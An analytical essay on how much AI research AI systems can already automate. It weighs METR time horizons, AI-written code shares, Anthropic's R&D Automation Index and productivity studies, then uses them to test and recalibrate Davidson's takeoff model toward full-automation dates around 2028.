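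Nobody has calculated the pay-weighted share of research tasks that AI could readily automate. The published figures measure the length of tasks AI can handle, how much code it writes, or how closely people supervise it. Converting any of these into that share requires further assumptions.

### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced a way to compare AI with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. An AI system's 50% time horizon is how long people typically need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. A system with a two-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and when it succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

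METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method. The tests consist of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI model six times on every task and then fits a curve of this form:

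chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which puts k at about 0.6. On that curve, the model would succeed on about 93% of ten-minute tasks and 56% of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate falls slowly with task length, so the horizon depends heavily on the success rate the user needs.

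| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected a calculation error, and the correction lowered recent models' results by up to 20%.

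From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in just under three years, doubling every four and a half months. Growth has sped up since 2024. The 2025 study found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, while METR's January update found one every 89 days for models since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, gives a doubling time of about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth each year.

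The best models in the series reached 16 hours in spring 2026, and METR warns that measurements above that level are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still growing quickly but becoming harder to measure. They tested only public models, and developers use stronger ones internally.

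Success varies a lot even among tasks of the same length, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do any software job that takes two working days. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which was close to GPT-5's horizon on an earlier version of the tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Davidson's definition of tasks AI can readily automate would include those it always completes, plus some of the mixed ones if checking the work and trying again is cheap. So at the horizon itself, AI could readily automate between one third and two thirds of these tasks.

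Real work is also harder to hand over to AI than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR compares the people who do these tasks to new hires or freelancers, because they start with no knowledge of the project. Someone who already knows the code would often need less time, so a 16-hour task may represent much less than two days of an experienced engineer's work. METR has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when its work is scored on overall quality instead of whether it passes automatic tests.

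Even if METR's tasks perfectly represented software work, to convert a time horizon into the share of that work AI can do, we would need to know how much of software engineers' pay goes to tasks of each length and how reliable AI must be before a firm would let it replace a person. If firms required 80% reliability, Claude Opus 4.6 would qualify only for tasks shorter than about 70 minutes. If firms could check results easily, it would also qualify for much longer tasks.

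### How much code AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Both figures are self-reported, and the companies may differ on what they count as AI's work, since engineers vary in how much of the design they specify before AI writes the code.

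Outside the AI companies, the share is probably much lower. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the main code-sharing site. That figure excludes rival tools and private code, and a commit may contain one line or thousands, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 80%. But Anthropic's staff have early access to its models and know them best, and other software firms would need time to catch up.

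The share of code that AI writes overstates how much of the job it can do, because engineers do much more than write code. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them writing code. If AI writes 80% of that code, it saves her 9.6 hours, or 24% of her week. If she spends an hour reviewing AI's code for every three hours it saves, the net saving is 6.4 hours, or 16%. In this hypothetical case, a company could report that AI writes 80% of its code while AI replaced less than a fifth of its engineers' work.

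The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. Anthropic describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. The same principle limits how much research can speed up when only coding gets faster. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, one reader considered the case in which half of the work isn't coding and extra code can't substitute for any of it. The whole process could then run at most twice as fast, even if writing code took no time.

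AI's share of the code also doesn't count the work of deciding what to write, such as an engineer's choice of one new feature over the alternatives. And now that code is easier to produce, people write programs that they wouldn't have bothered with before. These programs raise AI's share of the code without replacing any work that people did in 2020.

### The research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype "R&D Automation Index", intended to measure AI's role in research as a whole. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. The levels that matter most here are AL3 and AL4, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under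 close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to rate how much AI contributed to its research and engineering. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or "leads", and none of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

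The 26% looks like the figure the model needs, since it is a share of AI research and already above 20%. But AL4 still needs a supervisor, while Davidson counts a task as automated only when AI can replace the people who do it. How to count the supervised work makes a large difference:

- If only AL5 counts, the automated share is zero.
- If AI does 80% of each task that it leads, those tasks contribute about 21 percentage points. If it also does a third of each task on which it collaborates, these add another 21, for a total of about 42%.

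Davidson's framework supports splitting tasks this way, because the supervisor's work and the work AI does for her are separate tasks. But Anthropic hasn't published how much of each task AI does, so the 80% and the third are guesses.

The index also has a weakness that no choice of cut-off can fix. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the fraction of work done by AI is not very informative because AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a team does 100 hours of work a week, and AI can do 10 of them. Those tasks now take the team little effort, so it does four times as many. AI then does 40 of the 130 hours' worth of work, or 31%, even though it can still do only 10% of the original work. Davidson fixed his weights at 2020 values partly to avoid this problem.

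Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A model may rate its own contribution too generously, and written records may show AI's part more clearly than a decision two researchers made in conversation. But a bias that was the same in February and August wouldn't explain why the share rose.

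Benjamin Todd extrapolated the index and estimated that Claude would lead research at Anthropic in mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites this as one of several methods that give similar dates. The extrapolation uses only six months of data. It also assumes that AI will move from leading tasks to doing them unsupervised at a similar pace, but there are no data on that yet because Anthropic has recorded no AL5 work.

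### Can AI do a whole research project?

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line correction or a change of plan, which matters a great deal for how much of the job AI could take over. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress.

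An independent test had less favourable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the researchers repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

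Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the authors had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them strict judges. Still, this is the only one of these tests in which AI had to carry a study from an open question to a conclusion that experts would accept. The engineering was the part the agents could do, and it usually accounts for much of a research project's cost.

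Anthropic has some evidence that AI's research judgement is improving. According to gentic.news, the company compared researchers' next steps in work sessions with the steps a model would have taken. The model's choice was better 51% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and 64% with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, a gain of 50 percentage points. But choosing the next step in a session is easier than choosing the session's topic, and Anthropic still thought people were better at deciding which problems matter and when to abandon an approach.

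METR, an outside evaluator, reached a similar view in the autumn. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and about 15 interviews with key staff. Staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and less through work it does entirely on its own, though METR saw some signs that this autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised the report as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside readers can't check how close AI is to making those contributions.

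### An estimate for AI research

A better measure would start from a detailed list of research tasks. Economists who study automation usually use O*NET, a US database of about 1,000 jobs and the tasks they involve. Epoch AI argues that O*NET's descriptions are much too broad for tracking the automation of AI research, and has proposed a finer list. Companies could use this list to survey their researchers or to sort their records of AI use into categories such as writing experiment code and deciding which experiment to run next.

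Asking researchers directly isn't reliable either. When Anthropic used a staff survey to support its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, overly coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

Without that list, a rough estimate can start from the work researchers do. In the 2024 study *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers described six areas of work: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. The table combines these into three groups. The weights and shares are judgements, and the totals are for software research at a leading AI company.

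| Type of work | Weight | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering: writing, running and debugging experiments | 45% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Analysing results, reading and writing up | 30% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Choosing questions and designing experiments | 25% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Share of all research AI could readily automate | 100% | 14% | 28% | 42% |

Davidson's measure also includes research on chips. AI probably helps less there, because engineers have to test designs on physical equipment and a mistake can delay the work by months. If chip research is a third of the total, and the share of it that AI can do is half the share for the other work, the three estimates fall to 12%, 23% and 35%. A reasonable range for late 2026 is therefore about 12% to 35%, with slightly better than even odds that AI has passed 20%.

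The case for a higher share rests mostly on Davidson's definition, which counts what organisations could automate after a year of adjustment. Anthropic's index and the code figures reflect what they do today. Anthropic's August figure is also out of date. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training two more unreleased models between August and October. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, and attributes most of that gain to AI. Chips don't appear to be the limit either, since Anthropic was running about 30,000 AI agents at once on its most-used internal platform in August.

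However, all the evidence for high shares comes from work that people direct, check or correct. If every hour that AI saves in engineering requires half an hour of supervision, a large part of the apparent automation disappears. That would move the engineering share from the table's middle column towards its low one, which alone is enough to put the total below 20%. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that AI helped a good deal with coding but much less with other parts of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest this was still true that summer.

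The answer depends most on engineering, because it has the largest weight and the widest range. In the middle case, reducing AI's share of engineering from 45% to 35% lowers the total, including chip research, from 23% to 19%. More accurate measures of writing or literature review would change the total much less.

Even 12% is far above the model's original projection, in which AI could do at most a few per cent of research tasks in 2026 and wouldn't reach 20% until about the mid-2030s. It is also well above the level in late 2024, when, by John Crox's estimate, AI could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

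### Why the whole economy is further behind

Most paid work is harder to automate than software. METR has found that time horizons in other fields are growing at similar rates but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A programmer can run her code to see whether it works, and AI developers can train models on the same kind of test. Most jobs have no such test, because success depends on other people and on goals that nobody has written down.

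People's use of AI reflects this difference. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reported that coding made up 36% of use on Claude's website and app and about 44% of the traffic from businesses that connect their own software to Claude. Administrative tasks were also frequent, but education and creative work were far less common. Software developers earn only a small fraction of the world's wages, so AI use is far more concentrated in their work than its share of the economy would suggest.

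For other occupations, the closest measure to Davidson's is in Anthropic's Economic Index reports. For each occupation, Anthropic weights the tasks people bring to Claude by how often Claude succeeds and how important each task is to the job. By this measure, Claude can do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. But users probably bring tasks where they expect AI to help. Anthropic's *Economic Research* also reports that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Nobody tested whether a firm could do without the worker.

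Davidson's measure also includes the thinking that manual workers such as plumbers do, which accounts for a large part of the world's wages. AI does almost none of that thinking today.

As a rough calculation, suppose software work earns 3% of the world's pay for cognitive tasks and AI could take over 45% of it, the table's middle figure for engineering. Software would then add about 1.4 percentage points to the total share of cognitive work AI could take over. If AI could also take over 1% to 5% of all other cognitive work, the total would be about 2% to 6%, well below the 20% mark and at most about equal to the 6% that triggers wake-up in the model.

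This range is less certain than the one for research, because small changes in the share of non-software work move it a lot. It is also 8 to 25 times the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, measured as a share of the same total. Low prices and slow adoption could fairly easily explain a gap of 8 times. A gap of 25 times would require AI to be able to do far more than firms currently use it for, so the revenue evidence favours the lower end of the range.

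## Has AI sped up AI research as much as the model says it should?

If AI can already do 12% to 35% of AI research, that research should be moving noticeably faster than it would without AI. Such speedups shorten the model's span from about 12 years to about 5 in Davidson's best-guess simulation.

### From a share of tasks to a speed-up

By Davidson's formula, automating a share x of research tasks makes research between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)³ times as fast. The lower end applies if AI only matches people's output on the automated tasks, and the upper end applies if it does an unlimited amount of work on them.

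The exponent at the upper end depends on how well extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another, which economists describe with a parameter called ρ (rho):

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. If ρ were −1, the exponent would be 2. If extra work on one task could never make up for a shortage on another, the exponent would be 1, and AI's unlimited output would add nothing beyond the lower end.

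| Share of research tasks automated | Minimum speed-up | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| 12% | 1.14 | 1.47 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 26% | 1.35 | 2.47 |
| 35% | 1.54 | 3.64 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |

The 26% row uses the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led in August 2026. This input may be too high because people still supervised that work.

These figures describe how much more research work gets done just after the automation, but progress speeds up by less. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's effort, and Davidson ranked the size of this penalty third among the inputs that most affect the span. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, so the boost fades unless AI keeps taking over tasks.

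AI can greatly shorten the time it takes to cross the gap even if it speeds up research only a little at first. Suppose AI's share of research rises evenly from 20% to 100% as effective compute crosses the gap, and progress follows only the lower end of the range. The crossing then takes 40% of the time it would take without AI, which makes it 2.5 times as fast, the same factor that Davidson's simulations give. Most of the time is saved late in the crossing. Progress averages about 1.7 times its unaided speed until AI does 60% of research, and 5 times that speed afterwards. So the model predicts only a modest speed-up in late 2026, and finding one would be weak evidence for the much larger speed-ups it predicts later.

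### What developers gain from AI

The best-controlled measurement of AI's effect on developers found a slowdown. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers on 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast when their real speed was 0.84 times normal, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. Self-reported gains from other studies should be adjusted down similarly, though nobody knows whether the error is as large with newer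 tools.

Those tools are now well out of date, but repeating the experiment has become difficult. METR (2026) began a larger one in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that its data were unreliable, mainly because many more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too low. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers also run several AI agents at once. A developer with three agents might spend as long as before on each task and still finish three times as many. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

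Studies based on company records don't need to find volunteers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 figure of 21.2.

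The raw increase includes the effects of other changes at the company. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, they attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with developers who hadn't yet started, gave gains of 14% and 18%, but neither result is statistically firm. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

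The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't reverse merged changes more often, but that is a coarse test of quality. The monthly bill for the company's main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, so each pull request cost more than ten times as much in AI fees.

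He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for ordinary firms, because this company embraced AI and put no limit on its use. It may not be an upper bound for AI developers, who have stronger models before anyone else and work on newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. This difference may help explain why Becker and colleagues found a slowdown in mature projects.

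Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. The gap between coding and releases would be this large if coding made up about 36% of the work behind each release and everything else took as long as before.

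### What AI companies report

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, if each line of new code is as good and concise as before. This was his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

The gain in research output depends on how much of the extra code is useful. Suppose coding has a third of the weight in research and extra code can partly make up for less of everything else, so that research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code then doubles research output. If half of that code is padding or does things that hardly matter, useful code has increased only fourfold and research output rises to about 1.6 times its original level.

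*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects people's reports of their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic staff reported about 4 times in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks. Cunningham and colleagues think the Anthropic figure is very probably too high.

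Even an accurate figure for how much more staff get done would overstate the effect on research, because research also uses chips for experiments. Cottier and colleagues estimated that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If pay has the same weight in research as a whole, quadrupling what staff get done multiplies total research effort by about 1.6, and doubling it multiplies research effort by about 1.3.

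Two assessments of Anthropic are more direct. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that the company could attribute to AI. METR found that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, mostly because of AI. These findings are compatible, because if AI accounts for more than half of the increase but not all of it, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of between 1.5 and 2. Evidence from OpenAI is less favourable. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), read the company's results on real research tasks as flat.

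The table shows what share of tasks AI would need to have automated to produce each speed-up under Davidson's formula.

| Evidence | Speed-up | Share the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced open-source developers, early 2025 | 0.84 | None |
| Software releases | 1.3 | 8% to 23% |
| Pull requests at one software company | 1.46 | 12% to 32% |
| Technical workers' own estimates | 1.4 to 2 | 11% to 50% |
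| AI's part in Anthropic's faster progress | 1.5 to 2 | 13% to 50% |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates | 4 | 37% to 75% |

With 23% of research automated, the middle of the range for late 2026, the model predicts a speed-up of 1.3 to 2.2 times. Most of the recent evidence falls within the predicted speed-up range, and all of it is far above the original projection of almost no speed-up by 2026. But the range is too wide to be a strict test, because a 30% gain and a doubling would both fit it, yet lead to very different spans. The evidence counts mainly against the extreme case, in which AI has automated 35% of research and sped it up 3.6 times, since only the staff estimates support a speed-up that high.

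### The steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index

If AI were speeding up research across the industry, the best models should be improving faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a common scale for checking this. Epoch AI fits the index to 59 benchmarks, including METR's time horizons and tests of mathematics, coding and office work, and reports scores for 264 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

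The index has risen at a nearly constant rate since September 2024. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Both rates are just under 15 points a year, close to the fitted trend of 14. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. The trend fitted to earlier models predicted a best score of about 165 by then (90% interval 162 to 171).

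This steady pace also fits the compute data. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. If better software has the same effect as more chips, a gain of 14 points a year implies that effective compute grows about 8.6-fold a year, within the fivefold to tenfold range that the direct estimates support.

A straight line doesn't rule out the speed-up the model predicts. Software accounts for a little under half of the growth in effective compute. If AI had made software progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast since the start of 2026, the index would have gained an extra 2 to 5 points by September. The trend's margin of error is about 4 points, so only the largest of these gains would stand out. Slower growth in physical compute could also have hidden a gain from AI.

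The one clear break in the index, when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, came too early for AI research assistants to have caused it. John Crox estimates that AI could automate 2.5% of research tasks at that time, which would speed up research by at most 8% under Davidson's formula. The acceleration came from a new training method developed by people, and it was larger than any that AI has clearly contributed since.

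Anthropic's faster progress is also hard to attribute to AI. Its best score rose by about 9 points a year from February to September 2025 and about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. This is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. But the company began the second period three points behind OpenAI and ended it slightly ahead, so some of its gain came from catching up with methods and spending that had already worked for a rival. Each score is also uncertain by two or three points, so rates over such short periods are rough.

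### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

AI could make research faster without setting off an acceleration that feeds itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even with no further growth in researchers, chips or other outside inputs. In their model, that happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

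- the percentage by which software improves for each 1% of extra research effort. They put this at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the capabilities index, which nobody has measured well.
- the number of index points that come from multiplying software efficiency by 2.7, which is about 6.5.

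The product exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic staff became four times as productive over that period, each point added about 9%, which is below the threshold even with an uplift figure they consider inflated. If productivity only doubled, each point added about 4%.

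The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. If software efficiency is improving sixfold a year, as Ho estimated, while research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 9%, which matches the highest estimate of AI's contribution. But research effort may also be more than tripling each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If so, each unit of effort achieves less, and the threshold rises again. Doubling staff productivity would be too small a gain in either case.

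The loop could also strengthen. Cunningham and colleagues think that newer models add more to research productivity per point than older ones did. Davidson's formula has the same property, since automating another 1% of tasks matters more when fewer tasks are left. But AI may speed up only some kinds of research. Suppose a system runs two programs, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that program costs almost nothing to run, improving it further hardly lowers the total cost, and progress slows until AI can improve the other program as well. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI helps most where people can check results easily.

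*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one used for epidemics, which compares how much AI contributes to its successors with how quickly further progress gets harder. The paper shows that small improvements can start to compound before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be very fast without any compounding. The straight line in the capabilities index is therefore weak evidence against a strong feedback loop, and its steep slope is weak evidence for one.

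Davidson's three-year takeoff doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. In his simulation, money, chips and researchers keep growing throughout, and AI multiplies their effect. A loop that would die out without that growth can still shorten the takeoff considerably.

### The countdown to full automation

Davidson also estimated how fast software and chips would be improving, and the world economy growing, at various times before full automation. The figures are median doubling times, in years, from his 10,000 simulations. The last column gives the observed doubling times.

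| Quantity | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 to 1 |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.7 to 2.1 |
| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 | About 23 |

The rows imply very different times to full automation. Observed software gains range from two to six times a year, with a central estimate of three times, or a doubling every 0.63 years. On the countdown, that rate puts full automation one to two years away. The trend in FLOP per dollar suggests three to four years, and world output suggests at least ten.

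World output is the least reliable of these measures. Davidson warned that his growth figures were probably too high because the model leaves out delays in putting AI to work. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he added that output can become completely disconnected from AI's abilities, because work such as building houses needs physical inputs that thinking can't replace. Going from 100 billion to 1 trillion human-level AIs might raise output by much less than a factor of two. Slow economic growth is therefore compatible with any of the software columns.

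The model has a different problem in the software row, where its starting speed is too low. Before AI could help, software was already improving much faster than the ten-year column shows. The 16-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown measured in image classifiers is close to the two-year column, so anyone who read the table literally would have expected full automation within about two years at any point from 2012 to 2019. Davidson attributed the faster pace he saw in 2023 to "human efforts alone".

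A fairer test compares each quantity with its own earlier speed. In the countdown, software improves 1.2 times as fast five years before full automation as it did ten years before, 2.4 times as fast two years before, and about 15 times as fast in the final year. If software efficiency started out tripling every year, the same accelerations would have it doubling about every six months five years before full automation, every three months two years before, and every couple of weeks in the final year. So if full automation were two years away, software efficiency should be improving about fourteenfold a year.

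The observed rate is well below that. Ho's sixfold estimate would be 1.6 times as fast as the threefold trend up to 2023, which would put it between the five-year and two-year columns. But the two estimates measure different things, because the sixfold rate includes gains from post-training and longer thinking. AI research assistants can't explain much of the difference either, because Ho's data end in November 2025, and three months later Claude was still leading less than 1% of Anthropic's research.

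The other quantities show no clear acceleration when measured this way. FLOP per dollar has improved about as fast since 2023 as over the longer period since 2016, despite its recent burst. World output is growing at roughly its usual rate. The strongest evidence of acceleration is METR's finding about Anthropic. If AI has made the company's progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast, that matches the software acceleration the model predicts three to four years before full automation. But this evidence comes from one company over one year, and outsiders can't check it.

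Correcting the starting speed removes the apparent sign that full automation is only a year or two away. Full automation could still be less than ten years away, because faster software progress from the start also brings each level of effective compute sooner.

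## What does the model predict once its inputs are corrected?

In 2025 John Crox reran the Full Takeoff Model with newer data, using Epoch AI's interactive version. With the default settings, the model predicts that AI will be able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks in about 2036 and all of them in about 2040. With his corrected settings, these dates move to 2026 and late 2028. The new dates depend on two changes, one of which is supported by much better evidence than the other.

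### Faster growth

Crox first replaced the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements, which have effective compute growing about 12 times a year instead of 2.5. He made three adjustments:

- The share of the world's chips in the largest training run grows 2.5 times a year instead of 1.55.
- The share of world output that goes into chip research grows 14% a year instead of 1%.
- Spending on software research grows 2.4 times a year instead of about 1.2.

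He kept Davidson's figure of 1.25 doublings of software efficiency per doubling of software research. If research grows 2.4-fold a year, software therefore improves about threefold a year (2.4^1.25), which matches the measured trend.

Crox left world spending on chips unadjusted because he thought the AI boom had not yet raised semiconductor production much. The growth actually came from chip supply, so his version gets roughly the right total for the wrong reason, and the simulated share reaches its 10% ceiling sooner than the real one would. The error is probably small, since takeoff came only about four months sooner when he raised the growth of chip spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year.

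With these growth rates and nothing else changed, full automation arrives in late 2034.

### A lower training requirement

In his other change, Crox estimates how much compute full automation needs from what AI could do in late 2024. He put the effective compute of the best systems at about 1e27 FLOP. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, he calculated physical compute from the model's size and the amount of training text, then added software gains since 2022. For OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he had to guess the models' sizes from the prices customers paid.

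He then estimated that these systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, within a range of 1% to 10%. METR had found that mid-2024 models were roughly as capable as a good researcher working for 30 minutes. On RE-Bench, METR's later test of research engineering, the best models matched people who had about four hours. To check the low end of his range, Crox also reasoned that a researcher earning $500,000 a year might pay about $500 a month to hand over 1% of her job, and he thought the true amount was higher. He conceded that the range was hard to ground in data.

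In the model's code, 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute separate AI that can do 1% of tasks from AI that can do all of them. Crox placed about 5.3 of those above the point where AI can do 2.5% of tasks, which gives a training requirement of 2e32 FLOP, instead of 1e36, for AI that can do all tasks.

| Settings | Full automation | Years earlier than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2040 | |
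| Faster growth only | Late 2034 | 5 to 6 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 | 8 |
| Both | Late 2028 | 11 to 12 |

The two changes together save less time than the sum of their separate effects, because faster growth saves fewer years when less growth is needed.

Davidson himself had rerun the model with a lower requirement, a median of about 1e31 FLOP. That run kept the slow growth rates and gave a median date of 2033.7, with a 20% chance of full automation by mid-2028. Late 2028 was therefore already within the model's range in 2023.

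### A shorter automation span

With the corrected inputs, the time from 20% to 100% automation shrinks from about four years to about two. Crox gives two to three, since reaching 20% in early 2026 would leave almost three years before 100% in late 2028. The effective FLOP gap is 4 OOMs in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from how fast effective FLOP grows, which is about one OOM a year with the original settings and about 1.4 to 2 with the corrected ones.

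Effective compute already grows by about one order of magnitude a year without much help from AI, so any additional growth has to come from AI's contribution to research. In Crox's version, people still do most of the research in 2026 and 2027, and the pace barely changes until 2028, when AI can do more than 80% of the research.

The simulation also seems to recalculate the largest training run continuously, as if developers could immediately put every new method into a finished system. Real developers release models every few months, a delay that hardly matters over ten years but is noticeable over two.

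### Where the headline of 2030 comes from

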